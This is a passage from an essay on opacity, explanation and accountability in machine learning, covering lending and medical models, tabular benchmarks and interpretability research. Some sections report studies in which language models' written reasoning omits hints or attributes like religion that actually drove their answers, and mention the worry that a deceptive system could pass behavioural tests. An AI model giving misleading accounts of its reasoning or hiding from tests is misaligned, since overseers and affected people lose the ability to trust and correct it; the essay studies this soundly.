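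Finally, people can apply a traditional rule themselves, but they have to run the model to apply a learned one. Weinberger thinks this matters because a person who cannot apply the rule is no longer the one who knows it. Taken literally, the contrast is too broad, since a clerk could work through the loan network by hand, and forecasters need computers to apply the laws of fluid flow to tomorrow's weather. But people have no statement of the network's rule apart from the program. Forecasters can write their equations on a page, check them against a laboratory experiment and use them to design a pipe. Nobody can extract the network's treatment of late payments from its weights and use it in comparable ways, at least until mechanistic interpretability advances much further.

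The contrasts describe opaque models fairly well, but not all machine learning. They do not by themselves show where the opacity comes from.

### Does success show that the world is complex?

Weinberger's argument relies heavily on "It works!", which usually means that a model did well on a test set. Rodu and Baiocchi (2023), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call judging an algorithm by its outputs "outcome reasoning". They regard it as the main way people decide whether black boxes perform well, and argue that it does not suit a large class of prediction problems. Its most common form is the common task framework, in which researchers compete on shared data with known answers. According to the 2020 preprint of the paper, success in this framework is not a basis for deploying an algorithm. A model can therefore do well on a test set without having found a pattern that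 holds outside the data.

Even if it does hold, Weinberger's next step, that the model succeeds by relating a great many small details, may be wrong. Breiman's hepatitis forest used 19 facts about each patient, and nobody could have followed its votes. Yet Breiman concluded that virtually all of its predictive power came from a single fact, either number 12 or number 17. Even logistic regression did better with fact 12 alone (15.7 per cent wrong) than with all 19. With 155 patients, a difference of two percentage points is only about three people, so the exact figures mean little. But the example shows that an opaque model's success can come from a simple pattern.

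Rudin's argument about noise starts from much the same observation as Weinberger's, that everyday outcomes depend on countless causes. Rudin concludes that complicated models offer little gain, whereas Weinberger expects a large one, because such models can extract a little information from each of many facts. He suggests that a shop might predict someone's next book from everything they have ever bought and how fast they are moving the mouse today. Both could be right, but about different data. A model given months of a borrower's card payments might detect faint traces of a coming divorce. If the record holds only age, income and late payments, it may contain no such traces.

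The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a complex model to a complex world. Much of a model's complexity comes from the people who built it. Engineers chose the size of the loan network before training, and it would have just as many adjustable numbers if defaults depended on late payments alone. Training adds more complexity. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, with only three variables, changing only the random starting weights. He got 32 different solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of how the variables mattered. If those pictures conflict, at most one can be accurate, and the detail in the others came from the starting weights.

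If people try hard to find a simpler model and every attempt predicts worse, the pattern itself is probably not simple. This is better evidence for a defender of opaque models than a model's size. The gap between 12.4 and 3.4 per cent on letters is evidence of this kind, though it would be stronger if other readable methods had also failed. Weinberger says only that complexity sometimes lies in the world, and nothing here refutes that. But a person cannot tell from a particular opaque model's success whether its complexity lies in the world.

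Weinberger also moves too quickly from complexity to inexplicability. He writes that explicability is no more a property of the universe than being edible is, but then that inexplicability *is* a property of the universe. Whether something is edible or inedible depends on who is eating it. By the same reasoning, whether something is inexplicable depends on who wants the explanation, which is how Humphreys defined opacity. Weinberger could reply that the complexity of causes is a property of the universe, and that this complexity appears inexplicable to minds like ours. That is a sensible view, but it allows that better tools could explain some of what now seems inexplicable.

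Even if people can never understand some patterns, and nobody is to blame for that, their lack of understanding can still be a good reason not to rely on a model. Amodei's worry about deceptive systems would apply just as much if the systems' inner workings were complicated because the world is complicated.

### Andrews on learning without theory

In his first essay, published in Aeon, Weinberger also claims that learned models are better than people at "reading the world" because they find relationships in the data without being given them. Developers, he writes, typically leave out what people already know about how the data fit together. For example, they give a medical model the records but not the fact that smoking is related to lung disease.

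The philosopher of science Mel Andrews thinks this picture of machine learning is mistaken and harmful. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) calls the hope of learning from data without human preconceptions the "theory-free ideal" and argues that no method could achieve it. The argument goes back to David Hume. However often the sun has risen, those observations alone don't justify predicting that it will rise tomorrow. The prediction also requires assuming that the past cases belong together and that the regularity will continue. Machine learning extends patterns from a limited set of examples to new cases, so it needs assumptions too.

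The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s also support this view. They imply that, averaged over all possible learning problems weighted equally, no learning algorithm does better on new cases than any other. An algorithm that does well on actual problems must therefore suit the kinds of regularity those problems contain. Andrews grants that philosophers dispute how much follows from the theorems.

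In practice, people supply the assumptions at every stage. They decide what to predict, which data to collect, how to label them, what form the model will take and what counts as success. In Chi and Birbil's data, somebody decided how late a payment had to be to count as the outcome that mattered. In his own early success, Breiman used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical samples with 95 per cent accuracy. The tree chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions that drew on what chemists knew about the signs of chlorine.

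Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers gave it related sequences from other organisms, because positions that change together during evolution may touch in the folded protein. They also supplied known structures of similar proteins, designed the network for this one task, and used a loss function that penalised violations of the known bond geometry. Andrews contrasts this with a popular method for studying gene activity that researchers promoted as free of human bias. The method reduces data with a vast number of dimensions to a two-dimensional plot. When the biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried part of it on a shape they already knew, the plot obscured the shape and introduced groupings that did not exist.

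A defender of Weinberger can accept much of this. Andrews deliberately defines "theory" broadly, as any knowledge or concept of the subject, so it would be very surprising if any learning were free of it. Weinberger needs only the narrower claim that people do not write the pattern the model ends up with and may be unable to state it. AlphaFold's developers knew the geometry of the bonds and put it into the training, but that doesn't mean they could write down how the finished network gets from a sequence to a shape. Weinberger had already conceded the general point in 2020, when he wrote on his blog that human intentions and assumptions shape every application of machine learning.

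Withholding human knowledge also helped in one case. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor was trained on moves by human players, and training took months. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and reached superhuman strength within days. Fazi concludes that such systems use abstractions that people cannot adequately represent and that do not depend on human representation. But people first had to program the legal moves and what counts as a win. In Go those rules are complete, and the final score determines whether the program has succeeded. Medicine and lending have no such complete rules, so people must choose a stand-in for success, such as survival under existing care or repayment within two years.

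The claim about developers' reticence is therefore weak as a general account of why models work. The patterns in a learned model come partly from the world and partly from what people chose to record, predict and reward. An opaque model can hide those choices, and a user who believes the model reflects only the world will have less reason to look for them.

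## The case for accountability without transparent models

Even if nobody can follow the loan network, the people who chose its goal and training data can say what they decided and why. Defenders of a third position start from this fact. They think that Rudin and Weinberger both focus too much on the inside of the model, and that what matters is whether somebody has to answer for the refusal.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A person or organisation is accountable if it has an enforceable duty to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as an oversight committee, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. To apply the definition, people have to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. In the loan case, the bank's head of lending might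 have to answer to the applicant and the financial regulator for a wrongful refusal whenever the applicant complains. The definition doesn't mention the network's weights, but the bank still has to say something true, and defenders of the position differ on what that should be.

### Kroll on inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error. An organisation that uses a system has judged it fit for some purpose, so it must have had reasons, even if they were bad ones. Kroll wants outsiders to examine those reasons. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that the finished system does what it should. Engineers in safety-critical work already write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.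 An organisation that applies a learning method to data without asking such questions has chosen inscrutability, and Kroll would call the result malpractice.

Outsiders can also study a system's inputs and outputs. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rudin objected to a different ProPublica claim, that the tool depended on race. A count of errors is correct whatever happens inside the tool. Kroll adds that the disparity follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone. A court or a newspaper can ask the designers to defend that requirement.

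Kroll's argument works well for questions like this one, but less well when a reviewer needs to know what a model has learned. Kroll imagines a credit model that relies on how well borrowers dress, because good clothes are associated with high income, and thinks reviewers should reject it. They can if clothing is a listed input. But if a network infers how borrowers dress from card payments at certain shops, the design documents will not mention clothes, and reviewers may never think to test for them. Similarly, in the pneumonia project, a reviewer could have asked whether all past patients had received the same care. Without anyone inspecting a model, that question would have revealed the general danger, but not which patients the model would wrongly send home.

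Kroll acknowledges that audits can fail to uncover how a system works, and that the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". Until someone answers that question, malpractice will be hard to prove.

### Esposito on explanation as communication

Design records are useful to a regulator, but the applicant can't learn from them why the bank turned her down. Kroll is wary of individual explanations, which can become "just-so" stories. The sociologist Elena Esposito thinks machines can give useful explanations without becoming transparent.

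In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) starts from how people explain themselves. If a woman asks a colleague why he left a meeting early, he tells her something that helps her make sense of what he did, without describing the activity of his neurons. Esposito draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that thoughts never pass from one person to another, so each listener must build her own understanding from what the speaker offers. On this view, an explanation is a reformulation that suits the person who asked, and it succeeds if that person "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate".

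A machine's explanation could work in the same way. A separate program would produce it after the decision, perhaps as a sentence, a picture or a comparison with a similar case. An engineer would get a different explanation than a borrower would, and the bank would not have to simplify its network. Esposito makes this point in reply to Weinberger's earlier remark that demanding explanations could amount to "forcing the AI to be artificially stupid".

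Esposito accepts that the explanation will usually contain different information from what the machine used. This is harmless if the explanation is only a coarser description of the decision. "Your late payment counted heavily against you" leaves out the network's arithmetic and may still be true. But false explanations can also pass her test of success. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the late payment was decisive, when the network would have refused her anyway. She understands this, objects, and proves that she paid on time. The bank refuses her again, even though its explanation passed Esposito's test.

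Esposito's own aims require a stricter test. She wants explanations to give people some control over what machines do, so an explanation must be right about what the machine would do if the facts were different. Rudin's dilemma leaves room for such explanations. Esposito also concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the machine's results well.

### The double-standard argument

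Esposito complains that people expect algorithms to reveal their inner processes but accept rationalisations from one another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) develop this complaint into an argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A loan officer may take to a well-groomed applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite his income as the reason for the decision. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say how much each one counted, but nobody can see how the judge arrived at those weights. Research also suggests that publicity about a case affects judges much as it affects jurors.

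People expect judges to give ordinary reasons for their decisions, such as which factors mattered most, rather than an account of their brain processes. Zerilli and colleagues point out that software can increasingly estimate these factors for neural networks too. They conclude that the required level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They allow an exception where machines could do much better than people, such as in accuracy, but they saw no reason to apply it to transparency because they knew of nobody who had claimed that machines could be more transparent than people.

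Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque machines may be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. People know roughly what to fear from one another's hidden thinking because human minds are alike and change slowly. Learned models differ greatly, change fast, and may go wrong in ways no person would. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary one is a system that discriminates in new ways that are harder to detect than human discrimination.

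Hill overstates the case by calling human opacity "safe", given the history of human prejudice, but the argument only requires human opacity to be more predictable than that of machines. A bank that has employed prejudiced loan officers knows which groups' approval rates to compare, but it has no such experience with a new network. This is a good reason to examine machines more closely than people, though this could mean testing a model's behaviour instead of inspecting its internal workings.

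### LoBOX and the chest X-ray

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) turns the third position into a procedure called LoBOX. It distinguishes accidental opacity, which comes from causes such as poor documentation, confusing screens and secrecy, from "per se" opacity, which remains because the model is too complex even for experts. Under LoBOX, an organisation first removes the accidental opacity. If the model is still opaque, the organisation restricts its use and monitors it with approximate explanation methods. Since people cannot base their trust on understanding such a model, the organisation also provides audits, complaint procedures and human oversight that deserve their trust. If these reveal a problem, the organisation returns to an earlier stage.

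One example is a deep network that helps radiologists find lung abnormalities on chest X-rays. Even its developers cannot interpret its internal logic. Engineers use approximate methods to check whether its behaviour is drifting. The hospital limits what the network may do on its own and records every diagnostic decision. Patients get a plain-language explanation and can consult a human expert.

Suppose this network has the fault Rudin described and reacts to the word "portable" printed on some images. Good documentation would list the types of X-ray machine that produced the training images, which might give an auditor a clue. The engineers' approximate methods might highlight the corner of the image where the word appears. A radiologist would probably catch a false alarm, because she could look at the lung and see nothing wrong. She would be less likely to catch a missed abnormality if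 she relied on the network's output to decide where to look.

The hospital could expose the fault by comparing the network's error rates on portable and fixed machines, but someone would have to think of doing this, and the records would have to include the type of machine. The explanation given to the patient would not help, because "The system found signs of disease in your left lung" would sound just as convincing if the network had reacted to the label. The useful safeguards here are the records and the comparisons people make with them.

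Herrera and Calderón also wait until a later stage of LoBOX to ask whether a readable model could do the job. That is too late, because a deep network's opacity is irreducible only once the organisation has decided to use one. Rudin would ask the question first. In Herrera and Calderón's imagined loan case, similar applicants get inconsistent explanations and some groups fare worse than others. The regulator responds with public reporting, an ombudsperson and a ban on updating the model without recertification. If the problems persist, the banks may have to redesign the model. Organisations also have an incentive to describe avoidable opacity as unavoidable, so somebody independent would have to check.

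Herrera and Calderón say that LoBOX is a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet fully put into practice, so there is no evidence about how well it protects people. Their title calls opacity a feature, but their argument shows at most that good institutions can make it tolerable.

### Do stated reasons match what drove the answer?

If an explanation doesn't have to match the process behind a decision, it may be only a rationalisation. Researchers can measure how often this happens with large language models, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. They change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

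In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option; in another, the model itself had chosen it before. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs with a written hint. Another language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7 per cent of these runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for hints about the model's own earlier answer.

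These figures depend on how researchers measure them. A second method of judging the same runs gave 82.6 per cent. For the model DeepSeek-R1, an earlier study found a rate of 39 per cent, while Young found 74.8 per cent with more explicit hints and a different judge.

The difference between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for accountability. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time, but the final answer did so only about 28.6 per cent of the time. A customer who saw only the answer would often miss an influence that the reasoning had mentioned. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical questions. ChatGPT followed wrong hints 74 per cent of the time and Gemini 85 per cent, and both almost never mentioned them.

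*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, each written in two versions that differed in a single attribute. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications. When the sentence about religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, the reasoning described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one.

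The rejected applicant in that pair would have received a clear and relevant reason. He could have argued about his debts without learning that the sentence about religion had made the difference. An explanation can therefore pass Esposito's test and still mislead the person it is for.

The experiment also supports Kroll, because Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect by changing one sentence and counting decisions, without looking inside the model. When they planted secret biases in another model, the method detected 85 per cent of them. But it can find only the factors that somebody, or in this case another language model, proposes for testing, and a changed sentence may convey more than the researchers intended.

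The best evidence in favour of machine explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. Other language models served as observers and made each prediction twice, without the explanation and with it. The measure was:

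gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation removes 30 per cent of the errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20), and this share is the gain. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and the models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for them.

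However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Stated reasons therefore help predict how a model will behave, but an applicant cannot tell whether the explanation she receives is misleading.

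### Does human rationalisation excuse the machine?

Zerilli and colleagues could reply that loan officers might do no better in such experiments. That may be true, but it shows only that people and machines should meet the same standard, which could be a high one. An officer who turned people down because of their religion would still have wronged them, even if he sincerely believed their debts were the reason. The comparison is therefore a reason to distrust explanations from both people and machines.

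Zerilli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even when the reason was only that she had to make copies. They use it to show that people who have to justify themselves to a group may still give poor justifications. It also shows that a listener's satisfaction is poor evidence of an explanation's quality, whether a person or a machine gave it.

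The reasons people give for a decision can be useful even if they construct them afterwards. A judge who states a principle publicly commits herself to it, and lawyers can hold her to it in the next case. Nobody can hold GPT-5.2 to its principle about active measures, but a bank can make a commitment about how its network decides. If it tells applicants that late payments count and religion does not, it can adopt this as policy, test the network against it and answer for decisions that violate it.

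The bank can also test a network far more thoroughly than a loan officer. It can give the network 2,500 applications twice, with one sentence changed the second time, but an officer might remember the first round. Machines can therefore provide much more of this kind of transparency than people can, and Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception under which people may demand more of it from machines in such cases.

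### What the bank would have to provide

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revisits four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. So many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the harm it does. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, organisations blame the computer, and software companies use their terms of service to disclaim liability. All four could easily occur in lending. The bank might blame the company that sold it the network, and the company might blame the data and point to its contract. To prevent this, the bank has to name someone in advance who must answer for refusals and has the authority to reverse them, because an officer who can only repeat the network's output is not accountable in any useful sense.

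The bank also has to keep records of the purposes, assumptions and tests that Kroll asks for. It should also record the version of the network and the facts the network received about each applicant, so that an investigator can run the decision again. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* treats some transparency as necessary for accountability, because without it nobody can trace a harm to its source. The third position requires considerable openness about what the model does and how people built it, even though the model itself need not be readable.

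The applicant needs the power to contest the decision. She can correct a mistake in her own file, but she cannot discover an effect like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found, which shows up only across many applications. A regulator or an independent researcher would have to compare those applications, and would need access to the network to do it. If they find a fault, there must be a remedy, such as a new decision, compensation or the withdrawal of the model. Kroll observes that information about a fault has no effect unless the authorities act on it.

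Most of these arrangements take effect after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for loans, because a bank can reconsider a wrongful refusal. It is less acceptable for a patient whose cancer the network missed, and least acceptable for the systems that worry Amodei, which might do irreversible damage. In both of these situations, the people in charge need good evidence of safety before they use the system. An assurance case should provide it, but one that rests on tests of behaviour does not address Amodei's worry that a deceptive system would pass them.

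## Whether opacity can be removed, and at what cost

Outside tests would matter less if engineers could make models readable without losing much performance. They can try to build a readable model from the start, as Rudin wants, or train an opaque network and then work out what its parts do, as Amodei hopes. How much performance they lose depends heavily on the data. A readable model of borrowers may be almost as accurate as an opaque one, but nobody has built a readable model that writes text as well as the best opaque ones.

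### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's confidence in readable models stems from Breiman's observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, as the 32 versions of his small neural network did. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees with at most ten questions. Write L(f) for the loss of a model f, and L(best) for the lowest loss of any model in the class. For a small margin ε,

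Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

If the best tree is wrong about 20 per cent of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong about at most 21 per cent. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also defines the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all models in the class that belong to the set. It reports that this ratio is often large for tabular data in lending, healthcare and criminal justice.

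Breiman used the effect to criticise statisticians who read a model's weights as facts about nature, since an equally good model might give a different picture. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses it to argue against Breiman's own belief that accuracy requires complexity. If models are points in a space, with those that make similar predictions close together, a large Rashomon set will probably contain some complete neighbourhoods, each made up of a good model and every model within a certain distance of it. A complicated model often has a simpler one nearby. For example, a curve of risk against age with twelve bends may run very close to a curve with two. If the simpler curve lies inside the neighbourhood, it belongs to the Rashomon set and is therefore about as accurate.

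The argument depends on the assumption that simple models can closely imitate complicated ones, so a simple model is likely but not guaranteed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that data with a tiny Rashomon set is easy to construct, although most real tables seem to have large ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) offers a hypothesis that could give a bank a hint with little effort. If many different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

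Noise enlarges the set of near-best models partly by changing which models analysts choose from. If a bank tests a model on 1,000 borrowers, chance typically moves the measured error rate by about 1.3 percentage points when the true rate is 20 per cent, but by only about 0.3 points when it is 1 per cent. Noisy outcomes therefore make it harder to tell the best model from slightly worse ones. They also cause very flexible models to overfit and do badly on test data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction come close to the best.

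Two things limit what a lender can conclude from this. The amount of noise depends on what the lender records, so collecting more data, such as months of card payments, can reduce the room for simple models. The margin ε is also a choice. One percentage point is a small difference on a test set, but over a million applications it means 10,000 more mistakes. (The models in the set may also disagree about which applicants to refuse, even when they make equally many mistakes.)

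### Accuracy on tables of data

The older evidence for Rudin's view came mostly from individual cases, such as the three rules that matched COMPAS at predicting re-arrest and Hoadley's credit scorecard, which slightly outperformed a neural network. In her 2025 paper, she went further and wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". Researchers can now check her view more broadly using large benchmarks.

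*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that runs many learning methods on the same tables and ranks them with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method will beat the other on a table:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A) ÷ 400))

The strongest readable method in the following comparison is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. LightGBM, an opaque alternative, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

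The newest rivals are tabular foundation models. Developers train one large network on a vast number of mostly synthetic tables. A bank then gives the network records of its past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and the network returns a prediction without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on 51 tables. The last column below gives the average percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method on each table.

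| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Readable additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, the EBM beats the linear model on about 82 per cent of tables, but it loses to LightGBM on about 71 per cent and to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97 per cent. Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. If the best method's error on some table were 10, average gaps would give TabPFN-3.5 an error of about 10.8, LightGBM 12.1, the EBM 12.6 and the linear model 15.1. The EBM is therefore close to boosted trees and clearly behind the foundation models. Its rating is for a combination of several tuned EBMs, which is harder to interpret than one. A single tuned EBM is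 rated 1,220.

The linear model's poor result supports one of Rudin's replies to Breiman. She thinks he saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he compared forests with linear models and with decision trees built by a rough search. Modern computers can find much better small trees. An additive model can also represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot.

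But choosing a readable model now means giving up more performance, because opaque models have improved. In June 2025, *TabArena* rated the EBM at 1,292, LightGBM at 1,532 and the second version of TabPFN at 1,414. Ratings depend on which methods take part, so these are not directly comparable with later ones, but the order is informative. TabPFN was then behind LightGBM, and by late 2026 its successor was about 450 points ahead of LightGBM. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, gives that model almost the same rating, 1,866.

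Readable models do better in some settings. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on small tables with a numerical outcome, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten facts. An older version of TabPFN had the best average rank (1.63), but the EBM came second (2.26), ahead of XGBoost (3.30), another boosted-tree method.

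The EBM in this comparison was built using an opaque model. Jia and colleagues fitted TabPFN to each table and hid various combinations of facts from it to see which ones jointly affected its predictions. They then gave the EBM a term for each of the four combinations that came up most often. This is a practical compromise, since the opaque model helps choose the combinations and people can still read every term of the final model. However, some of those terms may involve three facts, which makes them harder to draw than a curve.

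*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a foundation model in which only the last step is readable. The model computes each prediction as a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and on 55 tables it was about as accurate as existing foundation models. A loan applicant could learn which past borrowers the model compared her with and how much weight each one had, but not why the model treated them as similar to her, because the unreadable part of the network computes the similarity.

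Choosing a readable method also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables. EBMs were among the best when the outcome was a number. When it was a category, such as default or repayment, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a table did not reliably predict which method would work best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

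The benchmarks contradict the general claim that complex networks cannot do better on tables, possibly because foundation models carry over assumptions from the tables they were trained on. A small, noisy data set may then support a more complicated prediction than training from scratch would allow. Still, the averages do not establish whether complex networks do better at predicting outcomes for loans or re-arrest, because some of the 51 tables are much less noisy than others and a method can win on many tables by tiny margins.

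These results also complicate Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where a readable model performs equally well. If the best foundation model nearly always performs slightly better, a strict reading of "equally well" would forbid almost nothing. Lawmakers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability, which amounts to choosing ε.

They should also be careful about what they count as a loss. Correcting the asthma weight in the pneumonia model would make it safer to use but probably worse at predicting deaths in the existing records, which would appear as a loss of accuracy on a benchmark.

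### Sparse networks for text

Rudin's argument does not apply to images and language because they contain so little noise. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, but two identical pictures always show the same object, so a flexible model can use much finer detail without overfitting.

OpenAI has tried to build a readable network for text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, on Python code. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is in use and each neuron exchanges information with many other parts. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

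They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they used a search to remove as much of the network as possible while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining parts form a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron is active at an opening mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers checked the circuit by fixing everything else in the network at its average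 value, which left performance on the task almost unchanged. Removing only the circuit's parts severely reduced performance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. Because a long list dilutes this average, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting a fault that nobody had been looking for is much stronger evidence for an explanation than its plausibility.

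For a network of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger network with the same number of remaining weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of remaining weights while keeping the circuits readable. Current language models have up to trillions of weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to use sparse models to interpret dense ones, by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and translating between the two. Their results with this method are preliminary.

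Even a sparse network is only partly readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. In the OpenAI model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6 per cent for another sparse model, 1.5 per cent for its dense counterpart and 0.4 per cent for a small dense language model called Pythia-70m. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no short rule that reliably passed. Some of these weights may be readable only together, as parts of a circuit.

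### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers who study finished networks can't control how many connections those networks have. Their first difficulty is that a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

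The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several concepts in the same ones. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent cats, cars and trees. It can give each concept its own pair of activations, which are the values of the two neurons:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so anyone who studies it alone will be confused. A later layer can still recover the concept. To check for a car, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the car pair and adds the results. For a picture of a car, this gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The same calculation with the cat or tree pair gives about −0.5, which the layer can treat as zero. The arrangement works if few concepts occur together. If a picture contains all three, the activations add up to (0, 0), and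 the network cannot distinguish it from an empty picture.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes the activations of the first network, turns them into a longer list of numbers called features, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × sum of the feature values

where λ sets the price of using features. The penalty is needed because the same activations can have several descriptions. In the example, a car feature of 1 rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so does a car feature of 2 together with a cat feature of 1 and a tree feature of 1. The first description has a sum of 1 and the second a sum of 4, so training favours the first. In a real network, researchers don't know the concepts in advance. They choose how many features to allow, often far more than there are neurons, and name each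 feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model, so part of Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to it too. It imitates the network's activations instead of its outputs, but its features may still differ from anything the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people, and a standard analysis found activity related to emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives, much as a trial tests a drug against a placebo.

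### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that he and his former colleagues had misread their evidence. He thinks researchers can study neurons directly, without first using a second network to untangle them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he believes the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

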